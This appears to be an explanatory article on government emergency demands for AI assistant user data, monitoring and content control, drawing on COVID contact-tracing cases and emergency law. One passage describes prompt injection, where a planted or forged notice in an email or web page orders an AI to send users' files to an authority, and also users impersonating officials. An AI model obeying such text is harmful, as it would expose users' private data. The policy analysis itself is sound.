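# How AI assistants should respond to government data and surveillance requests in declared emergencies

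## What an emergency demand on an AI assistant is and who receives it

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Two widely used assistants are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. People tell these assistants about their symptoms and family quarrels, and the companies keep much of what users write. Governments have long asked telephone companies and search engines for records, and they now ask AI companies too. Sometimes they also want a company to monitor its users or keep a subject out of the assistant's answers. In an emergency, they want these things sooner and with fewer formalities.

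The other side has four parties. The developer trains the model and sets limits on its use. The operator, a business or agency, deploys the model in its own product and gives it standing instructions. A hospital chain with a booking assistant is an operator, and so is OpenAI when it runs ChatGPT on its own model. The user types questions, and the model produces answers.

### Two meanings of "emergency"

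Officials and company lawyers use the word "emergency" in two senses. The first is a declared emergency, a situation such as an epidemic or a flood that a government has proclaimed an emergency under its law. The proclamation may give the government special powers, and it may let the state temporarily suspend some of its human-rights obligations. It applies to a whole territory and everyone in it, often for months.

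In an emergency disclosure request, an official asks for user data without legal process (a binding instrument such as a subpoena, court order or search warrant), saying that a person may die or suffer serious injury before a court can act. The government does not need to have declared an emergency. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose the data if it believes in good faith that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. The official must explain how the data would avert the emergency and why there is no time for legal process. The policy has no clause on declared emergencies. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm or death.

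Confusing a declared state of emergency with an emergency request leads to bad decisions in both directions. If a ministry cites a state of emergency and a company reviewer files the letter under "emergency requests", a demand that may concern thousands of people goes through a channel that skips the court. Skipping the court is justified only when someone will come to harm before a judge can review the request, and a proclamation that runs for three months usually leaves time for that review. If police are looking for a kidnapped child in a country with no state of emergency, a reviewer who thinks "emergency" means a proclamation will turn them away, and someone could die as a result.

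A less obvious error is to mistake a compulsory order for a request the company is free to decline. Under the danger-to-life exception, OpenAI "may" disclose data, and it decides case by case. But an order under emergency law can be compulsory if the law behind it is valid, and a company that treats it as optional may break the law or miss its chance to contest the order in court. The two kinds of emergency can also coincide, as when one identifiable patient is in mortal danger during a declared epidemic. Even then, the danger to the patient has to be established separately from the proclamation, and it does not justify disclosing everyone else's records.

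The danger-to-life channel handles few requests. According to OpenAI's *Government requests for user data*, the company received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, compared with 299 that came with legal process. It disclosed data in response to one of the 10, about one account. A channel this small is poorly suited to a ministry that wants a list drawn from a whole population.

### Three kinds of demand

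A demand for stored data covers records that already exist. Usually the official knows whose records they are. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn describes one such case, in which the FBI served a warrant on xAI for a known suspect's prompts to its assistant Grok. But an official may instead have the prompts and want to identify the user. In an American child-safety investigation, a ChatGPT user had shared some prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer, and the government served OpenAI with a warrant to find out who the user was.

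That technique is a reverse prompt search, a demand to identify every user who typed a given prompt rather than to provide data on a named account. Amy Abdalla judges the child-safety request appropriately scoped in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the Global Network Initiative, a membership body of companies, civil-society groups and academics. The government wanted one account in that case, but the concern is that the next request could seek more. Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably return a list of them.

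A demand for continuing monitoring asks for records that do not exist yet. The company has to decide what counts as a match, check conversations for it as they happen and report the results for as long as the demand lasts. OpenAI already has some of what this requires. It routes the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police, according to a company statement that Futurism quoted. Adapting a similar system to look for something else is probably much easier than building one from nothing, which is a reason to expect governments to ask for it.

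A government that demands control of content asks the company to change what the assistant tells people by dropping a subject, blocking a feature or adding an official message. Such a demand need not involve user data, so a company with an excellent privacy policy may still not know how to respond. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* treats these demands as a free expression issue, alongside older demands to remove content or limit access to it.

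Older procedures for removing content do not fit an assistant well. OpenAI requires officials who want content removed to identify it unambiguously. They can do that for a video or a shared conversation, but an assistant's next answer about a drug does not exist until a user asks for it. The government is asking for a change in behaviour across a topic, which the company can make narrowly, by filtering certain answers, or broadly, by altering what the model learns.

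### What the provider holds and what an agent can reach

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts and any files, images, audio and video that users upload. What users and the assistant write is content, while account information such as names, email addresses and login records is non-content data. OpenAI's American arm releases content only on a warrant or its equivalent, but may release non-content data on a subpoena. Some of the data belongs to people who never signed up, because a user who connects a phone's address book gives OpenAI the details of everyone in it.

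An assistant's memory feature carries details from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary is incomplete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a 2026 update as turning memory into something like an evolving profile of the user.

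A profile can contain inferences, which are conclusions about a user that the user never typed. If someone asks about folic acid one week and maternity leave the next, a system may record that they are pregnant. The inference may be wrong, and an official who reads the record later will not easily distinguish it from something the user said.

People also disclose a lot of personal information directly. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we're opting into* reports that The Washington Post analysed almost 50,000 ChatGPT conversations and found medical and mental-health details, workplace and family disputes, more than 550 distinct email addresses and 76 phone numbers.

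Conversations with an AI assistant can reveal more than the records governments are used to requesting. A telephone company typically has records of which number called which, when, for how long, and roughly where a mobile phone was, but it does not ordinarily keep the conversation. A search engine has the user's words, but only in fragments. A parent might search for "fever 39 rash toddler" and click on two links. The same parent talking to an assistant may give the child's age and medicines, mention that the other parent is away, and answer follow-up questions for ten minutes. The company also holds the assistant's replies, because it produced them. Pfefferkorn argues that American law on stored communications should treat both prompts and replies as content, as courts have treated search queries, and adds that the more a model can remember, the more complete a log of someone's life its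 provider stores.

An agent, meaning an assistant that can act in other programs on the user's behalf, can expose even more data. In Abdalla's summary, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that tools with access to email, workplace messaging or a browser may see private communications, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Users do not always realise how much these tools can see.

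A demand for stored records covers only the data a company holds, not everything its assistant can access. But the company may come to hold more as people use the product. Under the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, as captured by ConductAtlas, whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", the same category as typed prompts, and some connections stay open until the user switches them off. Anthropic may therefore also hold any email Claude has fetched, while the rest of the mailbox remains with the mail company.

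OpenAI's Computer History feature logs what a user clicks and types on a Mac. According to MacStories, the software turns those logs into memory files and stores them on the user's own machine, but when a later question uses one of the files, its contents are sent to OpenAI with the prompt. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reports that OpenAI says it does not collect or store what a user enters in the ChatGPT agent's browser.

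None of these lists shows exactly what a government will get, which depends, as O'Shaughnessy noted, on whether the company collected the data, kept it and can tie it to a particular user. The available data also differs between products from the same company. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI leaves the newest form of memory off by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using that feature.

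### Who receives the demand

A lawyer or a compliance officer usually receives an emergency demand. OpenAI takes all government requests for user data through a single web portal. Its American company answers requests about most users, and an Irish company answers those about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland under Irish law. Anthropic checks whether each request is legally valid and may reject one that is vague or too broad.

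If the conversation took place in an operator's product, the operator may be the right recipient of the demand. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, whose own agreements govern it, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* draws a similar line between consumer and commercial accounts. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, directs officials who want a customer's data to that customer, according to its *Law Enforcement Requests* (2023). If an official refuses, Harvey notifies the customer unless it believes the law forbids it. An official who doesn't want the customer to know therefore has a reason to try a company further up the supply chain.

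A government's demand reaches the model only indirectly, and often in a form that hides its source.

A government demand is most likely to reach an AI assistant through the operator's standing instructions. An operator that accepts a ministry's demand, willingly or under pressure, adds a line telling the model to avoid a topic or record certain remarks. AI companies train models to give such lines considerable weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers") and users. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names Anthropic, operators and users as the model's "principals". A ministry's demand that arrives through the operator therefore gets the priority of an operator instruction.

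A user may also claim to be an official, for example by typing that they are a police officer and need to know what another patient told the assistant. The model cannot verify the user's identity, and a real officer with a warrant would have little reason to serve it in a chat window.

A demand can also reach an AI assistant through text it reads while doing a task. An email or a web page can contain a notice, genuine or forged, ordering any AI system that reads it to send the user's files to some authority. Security researchers call this sort of planted instruction prompt injection. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists prompt injection among the known weaknesses of language models and examines browser agents that have access to credentials, email accounts and calendars.

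Finally, a demand can arrive through training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that it plays a crucial role in training Claude and directly shapes its behaviour. If a government persuaded a developer to alter such a text or a model's training examples, it could change the answers in every product that runs on the model. Users and operators would find no instruction in the conversation, and the model would have nothing to compare its new habits with.

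### An invented case: the epidemic

The government of an imaginary country has declared an epidemic emergency because a new infection is spreading. A company there, the operator, runs a health assistant with 5 million users. The assistant uses a model from a separate developer. People describe their symptoms and ask what to do. The app stores their conversations and a memory of their conditions and medicines.

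One morning the operator's legal office receives a letter from the health ministry. The ministry cites the declaration and makes three demands:

- name everyone who described a fever this week;
- flag future cases to the ministry as they appear;
- stop the assistant from discussing a treatment that the ministry has not approved.

Naming the users who described a fever is a demand for stored data. It is a reverse search, but a looser one than a search for an exact prompt, because people write "burning up" or "39.2", or ask on behalf of a child, and someone has to decide what counts. If one user in fifty described a fever this week, the list would have 100,000 names. Flagging future cases is continuing monitoring, and the ministry gives no end date. The order about the treatment is control of content, and it applies to all 5 million users, most of whom are healthy. The ministry does not specify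 whether the assistant may still explain what the treatment is or warn people against it.

The ministry has serious reasons. Early in an outbreak, knowing who is ill may let doctors reach people before they infect others, and some patients are already hurting themselves with the unapproved drug. The ministry mentions no particular person whose life depends on the data, though some people on the list may well be in danger. It has sent the developer a copy of the letter and wants an answer within 48 hours.

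## Deciding in advance what user data to keep

A company cannot hand over data it does not have. The ministry in the invented epidemic can ask for 100,000 names only because the health app stored what its users wrote. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that "if you keep it, they will come", meaning that a company that stores readable user data will sooner or later get a government request for some of it, and then more. The company has to decide what to keep before any demand arrives, because destroying records that a court or an official has already asked for may be an offence.

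Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic is probably the best test of this principle. In 2020 governments built systems to record who had been near whom, and many promised purpose limitation, meaning that nobody would use the data for anything but contact tracing. Their technical designs and laws differed, so we can compare how well the limits held once someone wanted the data for another purpose.

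### How the tracing systems worked

A centralised contact-tracing app lets a government use data on its own server to work out who met whom. Singapore's TraceTogether and Australia's COVIDSafe both worked this way. When someone registered with COVIDSafe, their phone uploaded details such as their name and telephone number to a national data store. Phones running the app exchanged encrypted messages over Bluetooth when they were near each other, and each phone kept a log of these encounters for about 21 days. If a user tested positive and agreed, their phone sent its log to the data store. Health officials could then see which registered users had been close by, and call them.

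Apple and Google built a decentralised alternative into their phones' operating systems. Each phone generates a random key every day and derives from it short codes that change every few minutes. It broadcasts those codes over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from other phones. When a user tests positive and agrees to warn others, the app uploads that user's recent daily keys to a server, without a name. Every other phone regularly downloads the list of keys, works out which codes they would have produced, and checks whether it has stored any of them. If it has, and the contact was close and long enough, it warns its owner. The matching happens on the phone, so the server never receives a record of who met whom. Alexander Dix, a former data protection commissioner for Berlin, describes how the operators of Germany's official warning app also mixed dummy keys in with the real ones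 so that nobody could count the real uploads.

Venue check-in apps such as Germany's Luca recorded which places people visited. A guest entered contact details once and scanned a code at a restaurant's door, and the system stored an encrypted record of the visit. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), nobody could decrypt the record unless the local health department and the venue both agreed.

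| System | What the central server held | What an official could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised app (TraceTogether, COVIDSafe) | Registration details of every user, and contact logs from users who tested positive and uploaded them | The names of registered users, and the contacts of anyone who had uploaded a log |
| Apple–Google system | Random keys from users who tested positive, and some anonymous usage figures | Totals, and keys that do not reveal whom anyone met |
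| Venue check-in (Luca) | Encrypted contact details and visit times | A guest list for a given place and time, if both key-holders cooperated |

Police can also get data from a phone. In a centralised system, the government can decode the log on a phone because it holds the key. A phone using the Apple–Google system contains only random codes, which identify nobody unless the police also have the phones that sent them. Neither design hid who had tested positive, because the testing service had their names.

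### What happened to the promised limits

Singapore's government promised to use TraceTogether data only to contain the coronavirus, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Officials had also said that the data was encrypted, stayed on the phone and was used only after a positive test (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). In January 2021 the government disclosed that police had sought the data in a murder investigation. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police demand data from anyone, and nobody had written an exception for contact tracing. The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, apologised to parliament.

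In February 2021 parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. These include kidnapping, rape, murder and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty, according to Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme. The law allowed police less access than the code had, but still more than the government had promised the public.

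The government argued for keeping some access. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, a speech to parliament as minister of state for home affairs, asked members to imagine police trying to prevent a second terrorist attack, when contact records might reveal the accomplices. Only an officer of inspector rank or above could make a request, and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. The one real request produced no data because the murder suspect had not installed the app. Police had made no other by April 2022, according to Shanmugam (2022), in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*. So the government broke its promise for a request that yielded nothing, though the records could still have mattered in another case.

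Australia's federal parliament passed the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* less than three weeks after COVIDSafe's launch. The Act set a penalty of up to five years in prison for using the app's data for anything except contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as keeping the system secure or investigating breaches of the Act. An employer who made staff install the app, or a shop that turned away customers without it, faced the same penalty. The Act also overrode any Australian law that conflicted with its prohibitions, which closed the gap Singapore had left open. Once the health minister declared the app unnecessary, the administrator had to delete everything in the data store.

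The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, confirmed in its *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022) that the administrator had done so. The inspector-general who oversees six intelligence and security agencies found no evidence that any of them had deliberately accessed or used the data. However, the OAIC identified 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks at state health authorities, where staff had, for example, copied app data into other records. An earlier OAIC report noted that the administrator had no measures to block the use of registration data awaiting deletion.

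Western Australia had its own check-in app, SafeWA, but at first no comparable statute. State police twice obtained SafeWA data while investigating serious crimes, and Sadler's *WA Police accessed COVID check-in app data* reports that they did so legally. The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* reports that the state government knew by April 2021 but told the public only in mid-June. It argues that the law should be in place before such an app is launched. The Parliament of Western Australia's *Protection of Information* Act (2021) became law on 21 June.

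In Germany, an existing legal ban did not stop police from obtaining data from the contact-tracing app Luca. After a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, investigators looking for witnesses asked the local health department for Luca data. *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the department simulated an infection at the restaurant to get it. The department then passed on the details of 21 people. The state's data protection commissioner, Dieter Kugelmann, pointed out that the infection-protection law plainly barred any use other than contact tracing (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022), and concluded that the officials either had not known the law or had disregarded it. Luca's developer said that it often received police requests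 and routinely refused them, but this request came from a health department that was entitled to ask.

For its most intrusive contact tracing, Israel used a phone-tracking tool rather than an app. The Israel Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service, had used the tool against terrorism, and the government turned to it for tracing in March 2020. Data and methods meant for security can therefore be repurposed for public health too. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), the Supreme Court of Israel accepted that the urgency had justified the first weeks of tracking but ruled that it could continue only under a law passed by parliament. One of the judges, Hanan Melcer, wrote that any such arrangement should bar the use of the data in criminal investigations and trials.

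Parliament passed a law that July allowing authorisations of up to 21 days at a time. The government renewed them almost automatically and put too little effort into developing the civilian alternative the law required, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). About 40% of the messages ordering people to isolate were unjustified, partly because the tool treated people on different floors of the same building as close contacts. By December 2020, the surveillance alone accounted for 7% of case detection, Lincoln Daily News (2021) reported. In March 2021, six of seven judges limited the tracking to confirmed patients who refused to say where they had been or whom they had met.

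China's health codes were coloured codes on people's phones that determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In June 2022, people who could no longer withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province set out to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. They found that their codes had turned red, as if they were an infection risk. The city's disciplinary authorities later announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without justification, and punished five officials. A system that keeps a live status for each person lets officials restrict people as well as learn about them, without having to extract any records. This matters for any assistant that labels its users by risk.

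### Which safeguards held

The promises failed wherever someone had the legal power to ignore them. Police in Singapore and Western Australia acted lawfully and were doing their job when they asked for the evidence. A company's privacy policy has the same weakness, because it may bind the company but doesn't bind a police force or a ministry.

Statutes did better, but they have two limits. First, officials have to know the law and follow it, and those in Mainz did neither. The law still gave the commissioner grounds to open proceedings and led the authorities to admit that they had acted unlawfully. Second, a parliament can change a statute quickly. Singapore passed a law on the police request about a month after disclosing it.

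Technical design protected people best when their data was never held in one place. 9to5Mac noted that the police could not have misused Germany's official warning app in the same way, because the Apple–Google system does not track locations. Luca's encryption was fairly elaborate, but it protected people only as long as the key-holders refused to cooperate. An AI company's claim that data is "encrypted" therefore means little unless the company also says who can decrypt it and what would persuade them to.

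A legal ban is still worth having alongside a good design, partly because of its effect on users. Australian guidelines for check-in systems, quoted by InnovationAus, state that an express ban on police access increases public confidence in the systems. Someone who suspects that the police may see a symptom report has a reason not to make one.

### What tracing achieved without names

This comparison would count for much less if the private designs had failed to slow the epidemic. The best evidence on this comes from the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales, which used the Apple–Google system. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months, when about 16.5 million people used it regularly and it sent some 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people it warned later reported a positive test, close to the rate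 among contacts whom human tracers found.

They estimated the number of cases averted in two ways. One was a model that multiplied the number of warnings by the share of recipients who were infected, the fraction of their infectious period remaining, the reduction in their risky contacts, and the number of later infections each of them would have caused. For example, if the app warns 1,000 people, 60 of whom are infected with half of their infectious period remaining, and those 60 cut risky contacts by 60%, the effect is like stopping 18 infected people from passing the virus on at all. The model gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.

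Wymant and colleagues made the other estimate by comparing neighbouring local authorities that had similar case numbers before the app's launch. Areas with more app users had fewer cases afterwards, and they estimated from this difference that the app averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, so both are weaker evidence than a trial would give. People in areas with many users may have been more careful in other ways, which would make the estimate from comparing areas too high. The model's estimate may be too low because it leaves out the effect of people keeping their distance simply because they had the app. The researchers thought the truth probably lay between the two. A change to the app's settings in late October 2020 adds some support for the app having an effect. After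 the change, the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings per case, and the estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended the modelling to the app's whole first year. Its central estimates were 1 million cases averted (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths averted (range 4,600 to 13,000). These figures call for some caution because the author affiliations include the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app, and because the results depend on assumptions about how far people changed their behaviour after a warning. Even by the low estimate, the app prevented thousands of deaths without ever giving the government a list of who had met whom.

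The design also limited what Kendall and colleagues could learn. They could not tell whether one person had entered several positive results on different days, and they had little data on whether people followed the app's advice. They also didn't know how many of the people it warned had already heard from a human tracer. Their ranges are wide partly because the app collected so little data.

Germany's official warning app could not help health departments with their ordinary work of contacting particular people. The app collected no contact details, and Luca filled this gap, an official explained in a letter published by the freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat (2021). Many German states adopted Luca, and the data that the Mainz police obtained came from Luca. If a system gives officials too little data to do their work, they may turn to a second system that collects much more.

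Another objection is that companies make this decision instead of elected governments. Apple and Google limited what governments could do with contact tracing on their phones, and an epidemiologist who wanted more detail had no say. An AI company makes a similar choice when it designs its product so that it cannot fulfil a health ministry's request for data. The English and Welsh results suggest that this choice can be defended, but only if the company has considered what the ministry needs and offers another way to meet that need.

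### Retention, memory and encryption in an assistant

Google later made a comparable change when it stopped storing Android users' location history. It announced in December 2023 that the history would move to users' own devices. Police had been serving Google with warrants for every user who was in a given place at a given time, and Pfefferkorn connects the decision with the large number of these demands. Police can still seize a suspect's phone, but they can no longer ask Google to search a central file of users' movements. They therefore lose leads when investigating real crimes as well as when conducting dragnets.

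An AI company can copy only part of this. A phone can store a location history by itself, but a large language model usually runs on the company's computers and has to process the text of a prompt to answer it. The company therefore receives every conversation in readable form, but it can decide how long to keep the data.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains how long the company keeps user data. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. For businesses that use the model through its programming interface, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some of these businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the content. For ordinary users, the 30 days start only when they delete something. Many people never delete old chats, so making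 conversations expire by default would protect more users than a delete button does.

Courts can also override a retention period. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might show users obtaining their articles through ChatGPT. In January 2025 Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve those chats, though she asked why the company could not separate and anonymise the data, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. In May she ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* pointed out that the order covered even temporary chats, which users choose so that a conversation will not stay in their history.

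OpenAI appealed, calling the order an overreach. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). The company still had to keep outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on, as well as data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said in October that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

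The order came from a private lawsuit over newspaper articles, with no emergency or government demand, and for months it overrode what OpenAI had told millions of people about deletion. A government with emergency powers could presumably seek a similar order. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Data a company never stores is much safer from such an order than data it plans to delete next month. A company should also tell users plainly that a court can suspend its deletion schedule.

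Saved memories need their own retention schedule. A memory can outlast the chat it came from, so even if a developer deletes conversations quickly, the most revealing sentence can remain for years. A developer could link each memory to its original conversation and delete both together. It could also refuse to save inferences about health, religion or sexuality unless the user asks it to, or keep memories on the user's device and send only what each question requires. These measures have drawbacks, since people like an assistant that remembers their allergies, and someone who loses a phone without a backup also loses the memories stored on it.

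Encryption protects stored conversations from thieves, but does little against a government demand if the company holds the key, because an official can order the company to decrypt them. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, is hard to apply here because the recipient is the company's own model.

Private processing is meant to avoid that. The model runs inside a sealed part of a server's hardware that the company's staff cannot inspect. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks cryptographic proof of which software is running there, then encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed part can read it. That part returns the answer and keeps nothing. Abdalla reports that participants in a Global Network Initiative discussion saw a role for such technology but noted that the protection depends on how a company implements it. The weak point is the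 software, because the company writes it and a government could order the company to change it. If the company publishes every version for outsiders to inspect, and phones connect only to servers running a published version, such an order is much harder to carry out in secret.

### Logs that catch misuse

The best argument for keeping more user data is that some people use assistants to hurt others, and a company without records may not notice. If someone spreads a fraud or an attack over several accounts and many innocent-looking conversations, only a company that can compare those conversations over time can detect it. Abdalla lists safety work, accuracy and personalisation among the things that suffer when a company keeps less data. Records can also help the police. OpenAI could answer the warrant in the American child-safety investigation because it still had data to search.

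How much to keep depends on how the company finds misuse. If an automated check reads each conversation as it happens, the company can delete ordinary conversations soon and keep flagged ones longer, in a separate store that few employees can open. That is probably the best compromise for a consumer assistant, but it has gaps. The check will miss kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of yet, and investigators who learn of an attack six weeks later will find that unflagged conversations from that time have been deleted. Keeping everything for about 30 days, and flagged material for longer, leaves some room to investigate without building a long-term archive of users' conversations.

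Flagged conversations are risky to keep because they are the ones a government would most like to see, and some will be false alarms, such as a novelist's murder plot or a frightened person's questions about poison. The company should therefore write down in advance which categories it flags, delete a conversation once a reviewer has cleared it, and keep a count or category instead of the text wherever that is enough. It should also resist adding categories unrelated to misuse, such as mentions of fever.

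Under zero data retention, the developer loses most of its ability to review past use. This may suit a hospital or law firm that keeps its own records and knows its own users, but as the operator it must then watch for misuse itself, and government demands for data will go to it instead of the developer.

Shorter retention alone would do little to protect users of the health app in the invented epidemic, because the ministry is asking about this week's conversations, which would still exist under a 30-day or even a seven-day rule. The operator would have had to build the app differently. The app could have kept each user's conditions and medicines on the phone, and stored conversations on the operator's servers only if the user asked. The operator could have given the ministry daily totals of fever reports by district, leaving out very small numbers, so that the ministry could see an outbreak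 coming without seeing who was ill. And when someone described a fever, the assistant could have passed on the ministry's advice about testing, much as the tracing app warned people without telling the government whom they had met.

The ministry still could not telephone people who ignore that advice. In a deadly epidemic, people could die as a result. An operator that chooses this design should be ready to explain to the ministry, before an outbreak if possible, why it accepted that risk.

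## Checking what a declared emergency legally permits

If a company does hold the data an official wants, it has to work out whether the law obliges it to hand the data over. The health ministry in the invented epidemic cites the declaration of emergency and nothing more. In most legal systems that is not enough. A declaration switches on particular powers that a legislature wrote down earlier, and each power has its own limits. The operator's lawyers can test the ministry's letter with five questions:

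1. Is there a valid declaration? The right official must have made it, in the form the law requires.
2. Which specific power does it unlock? The letter should cite a section of a statute, or an order made under one.
3. Does that power reach this company and this data? An order may bind banks but not software firms, cover only one province, or concern property rather than conversations.
4. Has it expired? Orders made under a declaration usually end when the declaration does.
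5. Who can review it? The company needs to know which court could hear a challenge, and whether it could rule before the deadline.

The company has no duty under emergency law if the declaration is invalid, the emergency power doesn't cover the company, or the power has expired. The official may still be able to use ordinary legal process, such as a warrant.

Checking whether a proclamation appeared in the official gazette takes minutes, but courts can take years to decide whether the facts justified it. For the first check, a company should confirm publication and then go on to the other four, because a demand can fail those even when the emergency is real. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government declared an emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004, eight of nine judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that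 there was an emergency. The court still ruled against the detentions, finding them disproportionate and discriminatory because British suspects who posed the same threat stayed free.

### What international law lets a state suspend

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects privacy in Article 17 and freedom of expression in Article 19. A state can restrict both rights in normal times, for instance by making doctors report measles cases. Derogation under Article 4 goes further, because the state formally suspends some of its obligations for a limited time.

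The UN Human Rights Committee is the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains when a state may derogate from the treaty, which means temporarily suspending some of its obligations. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the state must have officially proclaimed it. Each measure must be limited in duration, area and content to what the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must immediately tell the other parties to the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why.

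For a company, the comment's most useful rule is that a valid derogation does not justify every measure taken under it. The state must show that each one is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that in a natural catastrophe or a violent mass demonstration, ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly are generally enough, so the state does not need to derogate from those rights.

Article 4 lists rights that no state may ever suspend, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, protection from retroactive criminal law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Privacy and expression are not on the list, so a government can suspend parts of both in a grave enough emergency. A company is wrong about the law if it calls its users' privacy absolute.

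Governments have to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality whether they restrict a right in normal times or derogate from it. The fullest statement of these tests is in the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which a group of legal experts drafted at a meeting in Sicily. The principles do not bind states, but lawyers often use them to interpret the treaty. A necessary restriction must:

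- rest on a ground that the treaty recognises;
- respond to a pressing public or social need;
- pursue a legitimate aim;
- be proportionate to that aim.

The state must justify any restriction and use the least restrictive means that will achieve its purpose. Public health restrictions must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick. A derogation requires an actual or imminent danger, and the national authorities' judgment is not conclusive.

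The ministry in the invented epidemic has a legitimate aim and a pressing need, but its demand for 100,000 names may still fail the test if less intrusive data would be enough. The ministry has to show why it can't use daily totals by district instead, for example because it must phone people before they infect their families. Using the list later to identify people who had attended a protest would fail the test however serious the epidemic was, because that purpose has nothing to do with preventing disease.

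Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test for members of the Council of Europe. States may derogate only in war or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. They must also keep the Council's Secretary General informed. Unlike the UN treaty, Article 15 doesn't expressly require an official proclamation. Its list of rights that states can never suspend is shorter than the UN treaty's, and both lists leave out privacy and expression. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude in deciding whether an emergency exists and tends to examine their response more closely.

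These treaties bind states, so a company cannot refuse an order just by quoting them. It can rely on them where national law gives them effect. British courts apply the European Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. Canada's emergency statute requires the government to take the UN treaty into account, and a Canadian court relied on that clause in 2026 when it refused to defer broadly to ministers. American courts do not enforce the UN treaty directly, because the Senate approved it on that condition.

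### Three national systems

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. The president declares one and must specify the statutes whose powers the government will use, so a company can see which laws the government is relying on. Congress has written more than a hundred such powers into other laws, but few apply to a demand for chat records. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks in a war or threat of war. It covers equipment and does not mention stored messages. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers threats from abroad, lets the president block transactions and demand records about them, but not regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

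The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more likely to affect an AI company, and its main powers require no declared emergency. It lets the government require firms to fill its orders before those of other customers, and it lets the government demand information about industry. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A demand for users' conversations would probably be hard to justify under a law about industrial capacity. None of these statutes suspends the Stored Communications Act, which governs when an American provider may release what its users wrote.

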